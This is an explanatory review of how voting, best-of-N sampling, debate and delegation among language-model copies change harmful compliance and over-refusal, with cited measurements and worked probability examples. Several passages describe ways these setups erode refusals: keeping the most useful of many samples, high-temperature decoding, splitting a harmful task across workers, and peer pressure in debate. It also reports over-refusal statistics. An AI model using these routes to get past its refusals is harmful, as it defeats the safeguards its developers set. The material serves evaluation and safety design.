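# How voting, critique and role assignment among copies of a language model change harmful compliance

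## What model copies are, and how harmful compliance is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Developers train most such models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Many AI systems now run several instances of one model, or several similar models, on the same job and combine the results. The instances may vote, criticise one another's drafts or take different parts of the work. Engineers mostly adopt these arrangements hoping for more accurate answers. The arrangements can also make the whole system do things its developer wants it to refuse more or less often, because they change the point at which a refusal takes effect.

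When a single model is asked for a phishing email, a message that poses as a bank to collect passwords, it either writes the email or refuses, and its answer is the output. If five copies of the model receive the request separately and vote, some may refuse and others may write the email, so the output depends on how the votes are counted. Three refusals block the email under majority rule, while one is enough if any copy can veto the answer. In a system with a writer and a critic, the output is the text left after the last rewrite. The critic can stop a harmful draft, but it can also treat a refusal as a poor draft and ask for a fuller one. In a team with assigned roles, a planner may refuse the whole job or divide it, and a worker that receives one piece may find nothing in it that looks like fraud. The decision is then spread over several agents, none of which necessarily judges the original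 request as a whole.

A *copy* is one running instance of a model. An *agent* is a copy with a task, and possibly a role, tools and messages from other agents. The *aggregation rule*, such as the majority rule above, turns several agents' answers into one system output.

### What copies share

Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers set during training, so they start with the same knowledge, trained refusals and blind spots. They can have different prompts, roles and contexts, where the context is all the text a copy processes when it answers. Even copies with identical inputs can give different answers, because a model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

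Chance alone changes some refusals. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests 20 times each to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, varying only the temperature and the random seed. Each response was labelled as refusal, partial compliance or compliance, and 18–28% of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. With the temperature fixed at 1.0 and five seeds, the range was 13–24%. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token, it was still 5–12%, because of small hardware differences and noise in the labelling. The labels changed mostly on borderline requests. Larsen classed 89% of the requests for copyrighted text as unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm. Five copies voting on a plainly harmful request will therefore mostly vote the same way.

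In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models, in teams of 2 to 30 copies, 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split the error of each answer into a part shared by all the model's answers to that question and a remainder specific to that answer. The remainders of teammates were uncorrelated, so in that sense the copies were independent. But the shared part made up a median 91% of the variation in error, and averaging cancels only the remainders. Using 30 copies instead of one therefore reduced error by a median of 1.7%, when it would have reduced it by 74–79% without a shared error. The 91% figure is for numerical estimation and can't be assumed to hold for refusals. Copies probably share errors there too, because if safety training missed some kind of request, every copy has the same gap.

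Models from different families (lines of models from different developers) share fewer errors than copies of one model, but they still share many. In the same experiment, the errors of two answers correlated at 0.91 when both came from one model and at 0.59 when they came from two different models. Mixing five models of similar accuracy cut error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar gap for a panel of 21 model judges that labelled product data, with error correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different developers, with no publicly known link, that gave the same wrong answer on almost every question both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models shared more errors, as did *Great Models Think Alike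 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The advantage of mixing families may therefore shrink as models improve.

### Scoring harmful and harmless requests

*Harmful compliance* means carrying out, in whole or in part, a request that the developer intends the model to refuse. *Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request. Researchers measure both with fixed sets of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench contain harmful requests. XSTest includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and OR-Bench has many more prompts that only look unsafe. A human or, far more often, another language model acts as judge and labels each response. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the model gave unsafe help, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts it refused.

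The harmful compliance rate means little without the rate at which a system refuses harmless requests. A system that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero and is useless. This matters a lot for groups of copies, because if one refusal is enough to block an answer, harmful compliance will fall partly because the group refuses more requests of every kind.

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 models with publicly available weights. Across the models the correlation between the two was −0.032, which is to say almost none. Four of the models, with their rates on OR-Bench:

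| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

Safer models don't always refuse more harmless requests. Llama-3-8B is safe but refuses needlessly, while DeepSeek-R1-7B complies with harmful and harmless requests alike, which looks like a trade-off. But Qwen does well on both measures, and Airavata, a model for Indian languages, does badly on both.

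The near-zero correlation depends on one outlier, Airavata. Without it, the rates that Hasan and Biswas list give a correlation of about −0.40 across the other 20 models, meaning that models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to comply less with harmful ones. A correlation of that size still leaves most of the variation unexplained, so the advice to report both rates still holds. The models are also fairly old, and each gave one answer per prompt at temperature zero. Harmful compliance also varied with the prompt set. DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate was 29.71% on OR-Bench, 12.44% on XSTest and 0.22% on ToxiGen, a set of hateful statements about social groups.

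Harmful compliance is much harder to score than over-refusal. Hasan and Biswas had two judge models label every response. The judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. Most of the disagreement was over answers that helped a little or added disclaimers to the help. One of the two researchers then checked 50 cases on which the judges had disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge in 47 and with the other in 41. Those counts add up to more than 50, so the check is hard to interpret.

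In other comparisons, the measured rate of harmful compliance also depended on the scoring method. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight scoring methods to the same 1,040 responses. Human labellers counted 48 harmful successes, or 4.6%, while the methods gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. With one judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%. Keyword searches are less accurate than model judges. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a keyword detector missed most of the unsafe responses, while a model judge agreed closely with a human on a sample of 185 (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which used 6,442 human-verified responses, found that model judges were on average only slightly better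 than a coin flip in adversarial tests and tended to overstate harm. Model judges probably work well enough on plain requests but less well when someone has crafted the input to get round a model's training.

Studies differ in how they count partial compliance and in what they count as safe, so their rates may not be directly comparable. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a set of 49 hazardous tasks. It fully complied with 22% and partly complied with another 53%, so its harmful compliance rate is 22% or 76% depending on the definition. The definition makes little difference in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), where full compliance was 17% and partial compliance was 4%. A judge that checks only for harmful content will also mark a muddled or off-topic answer as safe. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026)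 audited 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from smaller models and found that only 40% were real refusals. In about half, the model had switched to another language or failed to produce anything usable.

### The single-model control

To find out whether working in a group changes harmful compliance, a study has to compare the group with the same model working alone, using the same prompts and the same amount of computation. Many studies compare a group with one quick answer from one copy, which mixes the effect of the group with the effect of more computation.

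Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates three ways to use extra computation: drawing more independent samples, thinking longer in a single thread, and adding agents that read one another's output. Only the third is a group effect. The paper audits nine published studies of accuracy. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single answer from a lone model, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared once the lone model could also draw several samples. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, a debate among five agents was more accurate than a single run (71.5% against 67.0%) but less accurate than a plain vote over five separate answers (74.7%), averaged over 14 pairings of model and benchmark.

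Matching the number of agents with the same number of samples is still too generous to the group, because agents in a debate also read. With K agents and T rounds, where each agent reads the others' latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives the number of single-model samples that use the same number of tokens (the fragments of text that models process):

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of one sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With r at one half, three agents over three rounds count as 9 + 6 = 15 samples. The lone model used as a control need not have exactly the same amount of computation as the group. We can credit the group with a gain only if the lone model had at least as much computation, and we can reject the gain if a lone model did as well with no more computation than the group.

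In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) use a stricter control, in which copies answer the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) ran a small test of this kind on one 8-billion-parameter model and found no difference between debate and private revision, though with 162 questions it could easily have missed a modest one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups when both had the same budget of thinking tokens. These results all concern accuracy. The control is more necessary in studies of refusal, where the effect of extra computation is harder to predict because more attempts give a model more chances both to refuse and to comply.

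### Changes that pass for a group effect

Groups usually involve more turns than single models, and extra turns alone change the rates of both harmful compliance and over-refusal. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested single models as a user kept pressing for something harmful. Nearly all responses were safe at the start, but about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. Extra turns can also reduce over-refusal. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), users with harmless aims asked questions that sounded harmful and then explained themselves. The 14 models met 10.5–37.6% of the users' information needs at first, and 37.0–75.2% after the explanations. The test set-up also affects compliance. In the developer's own tests, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam complied in 0.0% of cases when testers placed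 it in a prepared scene at the moment of decision, and in 14.5% when the scene unfolded through live interaction.

Agents that read one another's messages work with longer contexts, and length alone can change how often a model refuses. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested single agents on harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, but its score on harmless tasks fell by half over the same range, so the increase hardly reflects better judgement. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting level according to the results section. The decline began after 5,000 tokens, a length that a few rounds of discussion can reach.

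The most common confounder is the prompt, because a new role needs new instructions, and those instructions may cause an effect that is then attributed to the role. Ying and colleagues compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent delegates to another. DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 30.6% of the hazardous tasks in full when alone and 77.6% in the pair. But the delegating agent's prompt also included a clause pressuring it to perform. Without that clause, the pair's figure was 46.9%, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect of delegation came from the clause. The remaining 16 percentage points correspond to eight of the 49 tasks. GPT-5 did not show the same pattern. Its rate in the pair was 36.7% with the clause and 40.8% without it.

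Separate changes can also cancel out. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a planner that passes work to an executor, changing one thing at a time. With GPT-4o-mini as executor, harmful compliance was 43.3% both for the plain request to a single model and for the full pipeline. Between these two conditions, rewording the request raised compliance to 64.4%, and adding the planner lowered it to 41.1%, mostly through the planner's refusals. Changing a sentence in the executor's instructions lowered compliance from 60.0% to 13.3%. These figures also depend on the scorer. When three judge models rated the same outputs, the rates for a given executor differed by 13 to 28 points, as much as many of the effects under study.

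## Voting among copies that answer separately

In the simplest kind of group, each copy answers the request without communicating with the others, and the group's response then depends on how many copies refuse. Any difference between the group and a single copy must come from chance variation between the answers and from the voting rule, so we can calculate most of it before looking at any experiment.

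### The jury theorem

Suppose that n copies each refuse a harmful request with probability p, that n is odd, and that the votes are independent. The probability that exactly k copies refuse is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. A majority refuses whenever k is more than half of n, so we add up those terms:

P(majority refuses) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, over all k > n/2

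If each copy independently refuses a harmful request 80% of the time, a majority of five copies refuses 94.2% of the time and a majority of fifteen refuses 99.6% of the time. If each copy refuses only 30% of the time, voting lowers the refusal rate to 16.3% with five copies and 5.0% with fifteen.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, is the general version. If each voter is right with a probability above one half, adding voters makes the majority more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches 1. If the probability is below one half, that chance approaches 0. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original theorem's assumptions: voters are equally competent, are each more likely to be right than wrong, choose between exactly two options, and vote independently. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*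 that the theorem still holds with somewhat unequal competence. It depends much more on the voters being independent.

### Independent only given the prompt

Copies that receive the same prompt draw their answers separately from the same probability distribution. Their votes on that prompt are therefore independent, and the formula holds with that prompt's value of p. But p varies from prompt to prompt, and a hard prompt is hard for every copy, so a developer who puts an average refusal rate into the formula will get the wrong answer.

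In an invented example, a copy complies with probability 0.02 on 80% of harmful prompts. The other 20% fall into a gap in the model's safety training, where a copy complies with probability 0.7. One copy therefore complies with 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 15.6% of harmful prompts. If each of five copies complied independently with probability 0.156 on every prompt, a majority would comply with only 3.0% of them. Because the copies share the gap, the majority actually complies with 16.7%, slightly more than a single copy.

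Here, voting removes nearly all the accidental compliance on the well-covered prompts, which is sampling noise, and this lowers harmful compliance by 1.6 percentage points. On the gap prompts, where the copies share a blind spot, at least three of five copies comply 83.7% of the time, compared with 70% for a single copy. This raises harmful compliance by 2.7 points. Adding more copies raises it further, toward 20%, the level at which the group complies with every gap prompt.

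Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove the general result for questions with any number of possible answers. As samples accumulate, the most frequent answer converges on the one the model is most likely to give, right or wrong. They also bound how quickly this happens. Under that bound, a majority of 50 copies would refuse a gap prompt in the example at most 1.5% of the time.

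We can also express the blind spot as a correlation between votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use the formula

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where Var(p) is the variance of p across prompts and p̄ is its average. The correlation is therefore a measure of how unevenly the difficulty is spread, and it can be high even though no copy has influenced another. (Messages between copies add a second source of dependence, which the next section takes up.) A standard formula from survey statistics then converts N correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). In the example ρ is 0.56, so five copies are worth about 1.5 independent votes, and no number of copies is worth more than 1.8. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit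 from the variance of the vote share, which stops shrinking at p(1 − p)ρ however many agents vote.

### Where to set the threshold

A majority is only one possible threshold. Under a one-refusal veto, the system complies only if all five copies do. At the other extreme, one compliant copy is enough for the system to comply. The table gives the results for the invented example. The over-refusal results are based on each copy having a 5% probability of refusing any harmless prompt.

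| Refusals needed to block | Harmful compliance | Harmful compliance if all votes were independent | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (veto) | 3.4% | 0.01% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 16.7% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 17.6% | below 0.01% |
| 5 (one compliance is enough) | 27.6% | 57.2% | below 0.01% |

The one-refusal veto does far better than the majority vote on harmful prompts, because even on a gap prompt there is a good chance that at least one of five copies refuses. But over-refusal rises from 5% for one copy to 22.6%. The independence assumption also has its largest relative error under the veto, where it predicts one harmful compliance in about 11,000 prompts and the true rate is one in 30. When one compliance is enough for the system to comply, the assumption overestimates harmful compliance instead, because shared refusals protect the system on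 prompts that the training covers well.

The two-refusal rule beats a single copy on both measures in the table, but that result depends on how refusals are spread across harmless prompts. The over-refusal column assumes that each copy has a 5% chance of refusing any given harmless prompt. If the model instead always refuses 5% of harmless prompts, perhaps because they contain an alarming word, and never refuses the rest, every rule in the table has an over-refusal rate of exactly 5%, the same as a single copy. Real models will fall somewhere between the two cases, so a five-copy veto would have an over-refusal rate between 5% and 22.6%, and a developer has to measure it.

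The threshold also has to change with the size of the group. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers vote against the others in about 61% of cases. By the same arithmetic, if 20 copies each independently refused harmless requests 10% of the time, a rule that blocks after two refusals would reject about 61% of those requests. For this reason, some of the aggregation rules with a safety guarantee set the threshold from data.

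Voting requires a way to count the votes. With multiple-choice questions, a program can compare letters. With open requests, a classifier must first label each response as a refusal or a compliance, and the system must then choose which compliant response to output. How the classifier treats partial compliance can change the result of the vote. Of the answers that Larsen collected from Llama 3.1 8B, 83.1% were refusals, 5.9% were full compliance and 10.9% were partial compliance.

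### Drawing many samples and keeping the most useful

Many systems don't vote at all. They draw several answers and keep the one that a scoring model rates highest, a method known as best-of-N sampling. If the scores reward usefulness, a refusal will rank below almost any real attempt at the task. The system then outputs a refusal only when every sample is a refusal, which is the last row of the table. If a copy complies with a given prompt with probability q, the chance that at least one of n samples complies is

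1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the example, harmful compliance rises from 15.6% with one sample to 27.6% with five, 46.6% with 20 and 89.4% with 100. Most of the increase comes from prompts that the model nearly always refuses. On a prompt with a 2% chance of compliance per sample, 100 samples include at least one compliant answer 86.7% of the time. Unlike with the majority vote, the rate is not capped at the size of the blind spot, because with enough samples the system complies with every prompt on which the chance of compliance is above zero.

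Fortuna and Bertalanič use the same expression for mathematics and knowledge questions, where the rare event is a correct answer, so more samples help. Going from one copy to 30 raised the share of questions that at least one copy answered correctly by 5 to 20 points, depending on the test. A developer who adds samples to get this benefit on difficult tasks also raises the chance that at least one copy complies with a harmful request. Larsen similarly points out that repeated sampling can produce a compliant answer even to borderline requests that a model usually refuses.

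The selection can also be implicit. An agent that retries a step until it gets a usable result keeps the first compliant answer, and a vote that discards refusals as invalid also selects for compliance. A scorer that gives harmful text lower scores would reverse the effect, but it would have to detect harm that the answering model missed.

### How strongly errors correlate

The example used a correlation of 0.56, but measured values for copies of one model are often higher, at least on questions with right answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič ran 13 models of 3 to 20 billion parameters in groups of up to 30 copies. The correlation in correctness between two copies of the same model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. At that average, 30 copies are equivalent to about 1.3 independent votes. Accuracy under voting rose by only 0.3 to 1.3 points between groups of two and groups of 30. A calculation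 that treated the copies as independent given the question predicted the results to within half a point on average.

Eleven of the 13 models had to answer before giving a rationale. The two that reasoned first had a lower correlation (0.66 against 0.81), and voting among 30 copies improved them by 7.2 and 2.8 points. Most recent models reason before they answer, so voting may help them more than the overall averages suggest.

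In the same experiments, raising the temperature lowered the correlation among copies of Qwen 2.5 7B but left the accuracy of their vote unchanged, because the extra variety consisted of scattered wrong answers. A higher temperature can also weaken refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled at a temperature of 2.0, far above normal settings. On prompts that the models refuse at temperature zero, 43% of samples departed from the usual refusal within the first four tokens, and about half of those no longer began with any known refusal phrase. On prompts that the models answer harmlessly at temperature zero, 0.7% to 1.4% of samples were harmful. These rates are low, but they would rise in a system that keeps the most useful of many samples.

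Giving the copies different inputs seems to work better than adding randomness. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three versions of one model to classify speakers at city council meetings, giving each version different examples and a different amount of surrounding audio. For each version, between 24% and 30% of its errors were ones that neither of the others made. The three versions were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate, one point better than the best version.

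Mixing models from different developers also helps, but only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models were both highly confident in some of the same wrong answers, but the sample was only 46 questions and the overlap was not statistically significant.

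Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best single member reached 71.8%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the panel's shortfall from 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli used the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, and the annotators often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.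 But the pattern also held on a dataset with only two options and on a test of which of two responses is better.

Those 51 items matter most for a veto, which can work whenever one member gets the answer right but can't help when all of them fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports more hopeful results. A majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3% of legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The group can't reliably use that correct answer on a legal question because nobody can tell which model to believe. However, a system can treat any refusal as final without knowing which model is right. If refusals behave like these answers, a veto across several models would catch many harmful requests that a majority lets through, but it would also cause the over-refusal already described.

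A developer who wants such a group could choose members by how differently they write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of text from 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns that two models shared. They then counted shared wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, correcting for chance. The corrected agreement was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted this agreement.

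### Votes on safety questions

Nearly all of these correlations come from questions with a fixed set of answers or a single right number. There are few direct measurements of refusal votes on open requests, and Larsen's repeated sampling comes closest. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer had the same label as the majority of all 20 answers on 92.5% of the harmful requests. The majority of three answers matched on 95.1%, and the majority of five on 96.3%. So a vote over 20 answers would change the outcome on about 7.5% of requests, moving each towards what the model usually does, which may be to comply. Votes would be closest on requests for copyrighted text, which had the highest rate of full compliance, at 45.9%. Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions, but the experiment measured how stable the labels are and did not test whether a vote lowers harmful compliance.

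Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of voting on safety material in *SafeLawBench*, using 24,860 multiple-choice questions they wrote from the law of mainland China and Hong Kong. The topics range from national security to animal welfare, and the wrong options represent unlawful choices. For 20 models, they compared the most frequent of several sampled answers with a single answer. Voting improved the average accuracy of 18 models, but the gains were mostly modest, such as 0.8 points for GPT-4o and 2.4 for Llama-3.1-70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed because it gave almost the same answers every time. Vicuna-7B, an older and inconsistent model, gained most. The larger Vicuna-13B, which was right only 30.0% of the time, lost 0.6 points.

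Voting improved Vicuna-7B's accuracy even though the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. This fits the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, because with several options the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong one. A vote between refusing and complying has only two options, so if a model complies with a harmful prompt more than half the time, taking the majority makes it comply more often.

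Cao and colleagues also computed accuracy as correct answers divided by all questions, so a refusal counted against the model. Several models refused some questions, and Vicuna-7B refused 721. A vote that overruled those refusals would have raised the score. The benchmark therefore measures whether voting helps a model recognise the lawful option, not whether it helps a model decline a harmful request.

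*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined dangerous mistakes under voting, using 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked each wrong option that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on it. The researchers formed four fixed groups of three models and took each group's majority answer. One group combined three sizes of the same model family, and the others mixed families. Each group answered from its own knowledge, with reference articles retrieved from a radiology site, and with a helpful explanation that contained one distracting sentence.

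The groups did better than the average of all 34 models in the study, but that average included some very small models. The average group was less accurate and made more high-risk errors than the best of its own three members. The researchers also counted synchronised failures, in which all three members chose the same wrong option. These made up 5.9% of questions when the models relied on their own knowledge and 6.5% with retrieved articles. If three independent models were each wrong on 20% of questions, all three would be wrong together on 0.8%, and would choose the same wrong option even less often. The group of the largest models had the highest rate of synchronised failures, at 9.0% of questions with retrieved articles. It was wrong on 13.0% in total, so roughly two-thirds of its errors were unanimous, and a reader who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would not have caught them.

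Wind and colleagues also tried voting over repeated samples of single models, usually 20 per question. Across eight models, high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1% without articles and from 7.4% to 6.9% with them. No average changed by more than a percentage point. The high-risk errors were concentrated in a small set of questions. On each of the 15 worst, more than half of the 34 models chose a high-risk option, and all 34 answered two of those questions wrongly. These questions are like the gap prompts in the invented example, and more votes could not fix them. But when the models received a clinician's explanation of the case, high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6% across all 34. The clinician knew the right answer when writing the explanation, so this gain is an upper limit on what better information could achieve.

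## How a copy changes its answer after reading the others

The votes in the previous section came from copies that answered separately. Many systems show each copy the others' answers and let it answer again before counting the votes. Each copy's second answer then depends on the others' first answers, so the votes are no longer independent even on a single prompt.

*Conformity* means changing an answer towards the one other agents gave. In the early 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had named the same wrong line. Participants repeated the wrong answer in about 32% of these trials, but in about 5.5% when one of the actors gave the right answer.

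The standard test of conformity in language models follows Asch's design. A model first answers a question alone. The researcher then presents the question again with answers attributed to several peers, and the model answers again. The conformity rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model changes to the peers' wrong answer. The peers' answers are usually scripted so that every model faces the same pressure.

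Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested how often 11 models switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the answers of six scripted peers. After one round of wrong answers from the peers, the largest model from each of five series gave up between 10.0% and 39.7% of its correct answers, and the small Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3%. Peers with a longer record of correct answers had more influence. Llama 3 70B gave up 33.9% of its correct answers when the peers had been right in one earlier round, and 44.4% when they had been right in five.

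Models conform most when they can't check the answer themselves. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it on 22.8% of the general-knowledge questions they had first got right, 54.8% of hard science questions and 71.0% of questions about obscure facts. A single wrong peer had this effect on 11.2% of the general-knowledge questions. Across the 57 subjects in the general-knowledge set, conformity fell steeply as accuracy rose (correlation −0.92), while model size made no difference. Compared with peers who only stated their answer, those who sounded certain had less influence and those who added a one-line reason had slightly more.

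These tests used factual questions. Safety training acts directly on refusals, so a copy may hold to a refusal more or less firmly than to a fact. If refusals follow the same pattern, copies will keep refusing plainly harmful requests and give way on borderline ones, where Larsen found that even a single copy's answers vary from run to run. Of the studies in this section, only the debate experiment by Batra and colleagues includes refusals.

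### What conformity does to a voting rule

An invented example shows how conformity could change harmful compliance. Suppose three copies each refuse a harmful request 70% of the time. They then read one another's answers, and a copy outnumbered two to one always switches to the other two's answer.

| Rule | Harmful compliance before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal blocks (veto) | 2.7% | 21.6% |
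| Majority | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| One compliance is enough | 65.7% | 21.6% |

If an outnumbered copy always adopts the majority's answer, all three rules give the same result as a majority vote. This weakens the veto most, because the veto relies on a single copy's refusal, and that copy now switches when the other two comply. Even if the outnumbered copy switches only half of the time, harmful compliance under the veto rises to about 12%. A system that keeps any compliant answer becomes safer, because a single compliant copy switches to refusing when the other two refuse.

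The exchange reduces over-refusal under the veto for the same reason that it increases harmful compliance. If each copy independently refuses a harmless request 5% of the time, the veto blocks 14.3% of harmless requests before the exchange and 0.7% after it. The effect in real groups depends on how often an outnumbered copy switches and how often it instead wins over the others.

### Debate compared with private reflection

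Batra and colleagues measured this in groups of three copies of the same small open model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. Their test set, MAD Bench, has 2,400 questions: 800 on knowledge and reasoning, 800 on values, and 800 on safety and refusal. Each copy answered alone, then debated for three rounds, reading the others' latest responses in each round. In the control condition, the copies reflected privately for three rounds instead.

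The researchers first tested when a copy settles on its new answer. They took the cases in which a copy had changed its answer, removed all the reasoning it had written in that round, and made it answer immediately. For Qwen, this immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of the changes made in debate and 22.3% of those made in private reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. So in roughly half to two-thirds of the changes made in debate, the copy was already leaning toward its new answer after reading its peers' messages and before writing any argument. The reasoning a copy writes when it drops a refusal may therefore be a justification for a choice that those messages had already produced.

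Two further checks on Qwen gave mixed support. Adding neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between debate and private reflection intact. Adding the model's reasoning about an unrelated question shrank the gap from 43.0 to 4.6 points, mainly because the reflection figure rose to 48.0%. The debate figure was still 52.6%, so the unrelated text did not erase most of the early decisions.

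To find out which part of a peer's message changes the model's answer, the researchers measured the ratio of the model's probability of giving the peer's answer to its probability of repeating its own. On Qwen, full messages from disagreeing peers multiplied this ratio by about 7. The answers alone multiplied it by 1.8, and the reasoning without the final answer line multiplied it by 3.7. The conclusion is usually clear from the reasoning, so the 3.7 probably includes some of the effect of the answer itself.

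A one-sentence description of a peer, which the model could not verify, also changed how much influence the peer had. Describing the peer as having a strong rather than a poor record on similar questions multiplied the ratio by 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Describing it as a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public had a much smaller effect, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Presenting the same text as the copy's own earlier answer rather than a peer's response multiplied the ratio by 2.1 to 3.7.

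Debate was only slightly more accurate than a majority vote over the first answers, by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen and Gemma and by 0.5 points on Llama, where the gain could be chance. But the share of questions on which all three copies gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 points higher after debate than after private reflection. When the copies started with a two-to-one split, debate brought them to unanimity more than twice as often as reflection did, and in 73–83% of those cases they settled on the majority's original answer. So real groups mostly behave like the invented example, but they settle on the minority answer about a fifth of the time.

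Batra and colleagues also expressed the result as a number of effective independent voters, using the formula from the previous section. On questions where the copies first disagreed, three debating copies were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that reflected alone. The number falls to one when the copies always agree, whether they are right or wrong. It therefore measures how much the second and third copies add, not whether the shared answer is good.

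### The safety and refusal questions

The 800 safety questions include 310 harmful requests that a copy should refuse and 130 harmless ones that look alarming. Another 180 are scenarios that could lead a model to deceive, and the last 180 are borderline requests with no reference answer. The table gives the results for the questions with a reference answer. Batra and colleagues did not publish separate figures for Gemma.

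| Model and questions | Majority correct: first vote → after debate | Unanimous and wrong: after reflection → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all | 88.0% → 89.2% | 6.6% → 9.8% |
| Qwen, safety | 87.9% → 89.4% | 6.9% → 10.1% |
| Llama, all | 77.3% → 77.8% | 11.8% → 19.2% |
| Llama, safety | 73.9% → 78.1% | 16.0% → 19.8% |

On safety questions, debate made the majority answer more accurate, but it also made the copies agree unanimously on a wrong answer more often. Both can happen because debate turns two-to-one splits into unanimous answers, some correct and some wrong.

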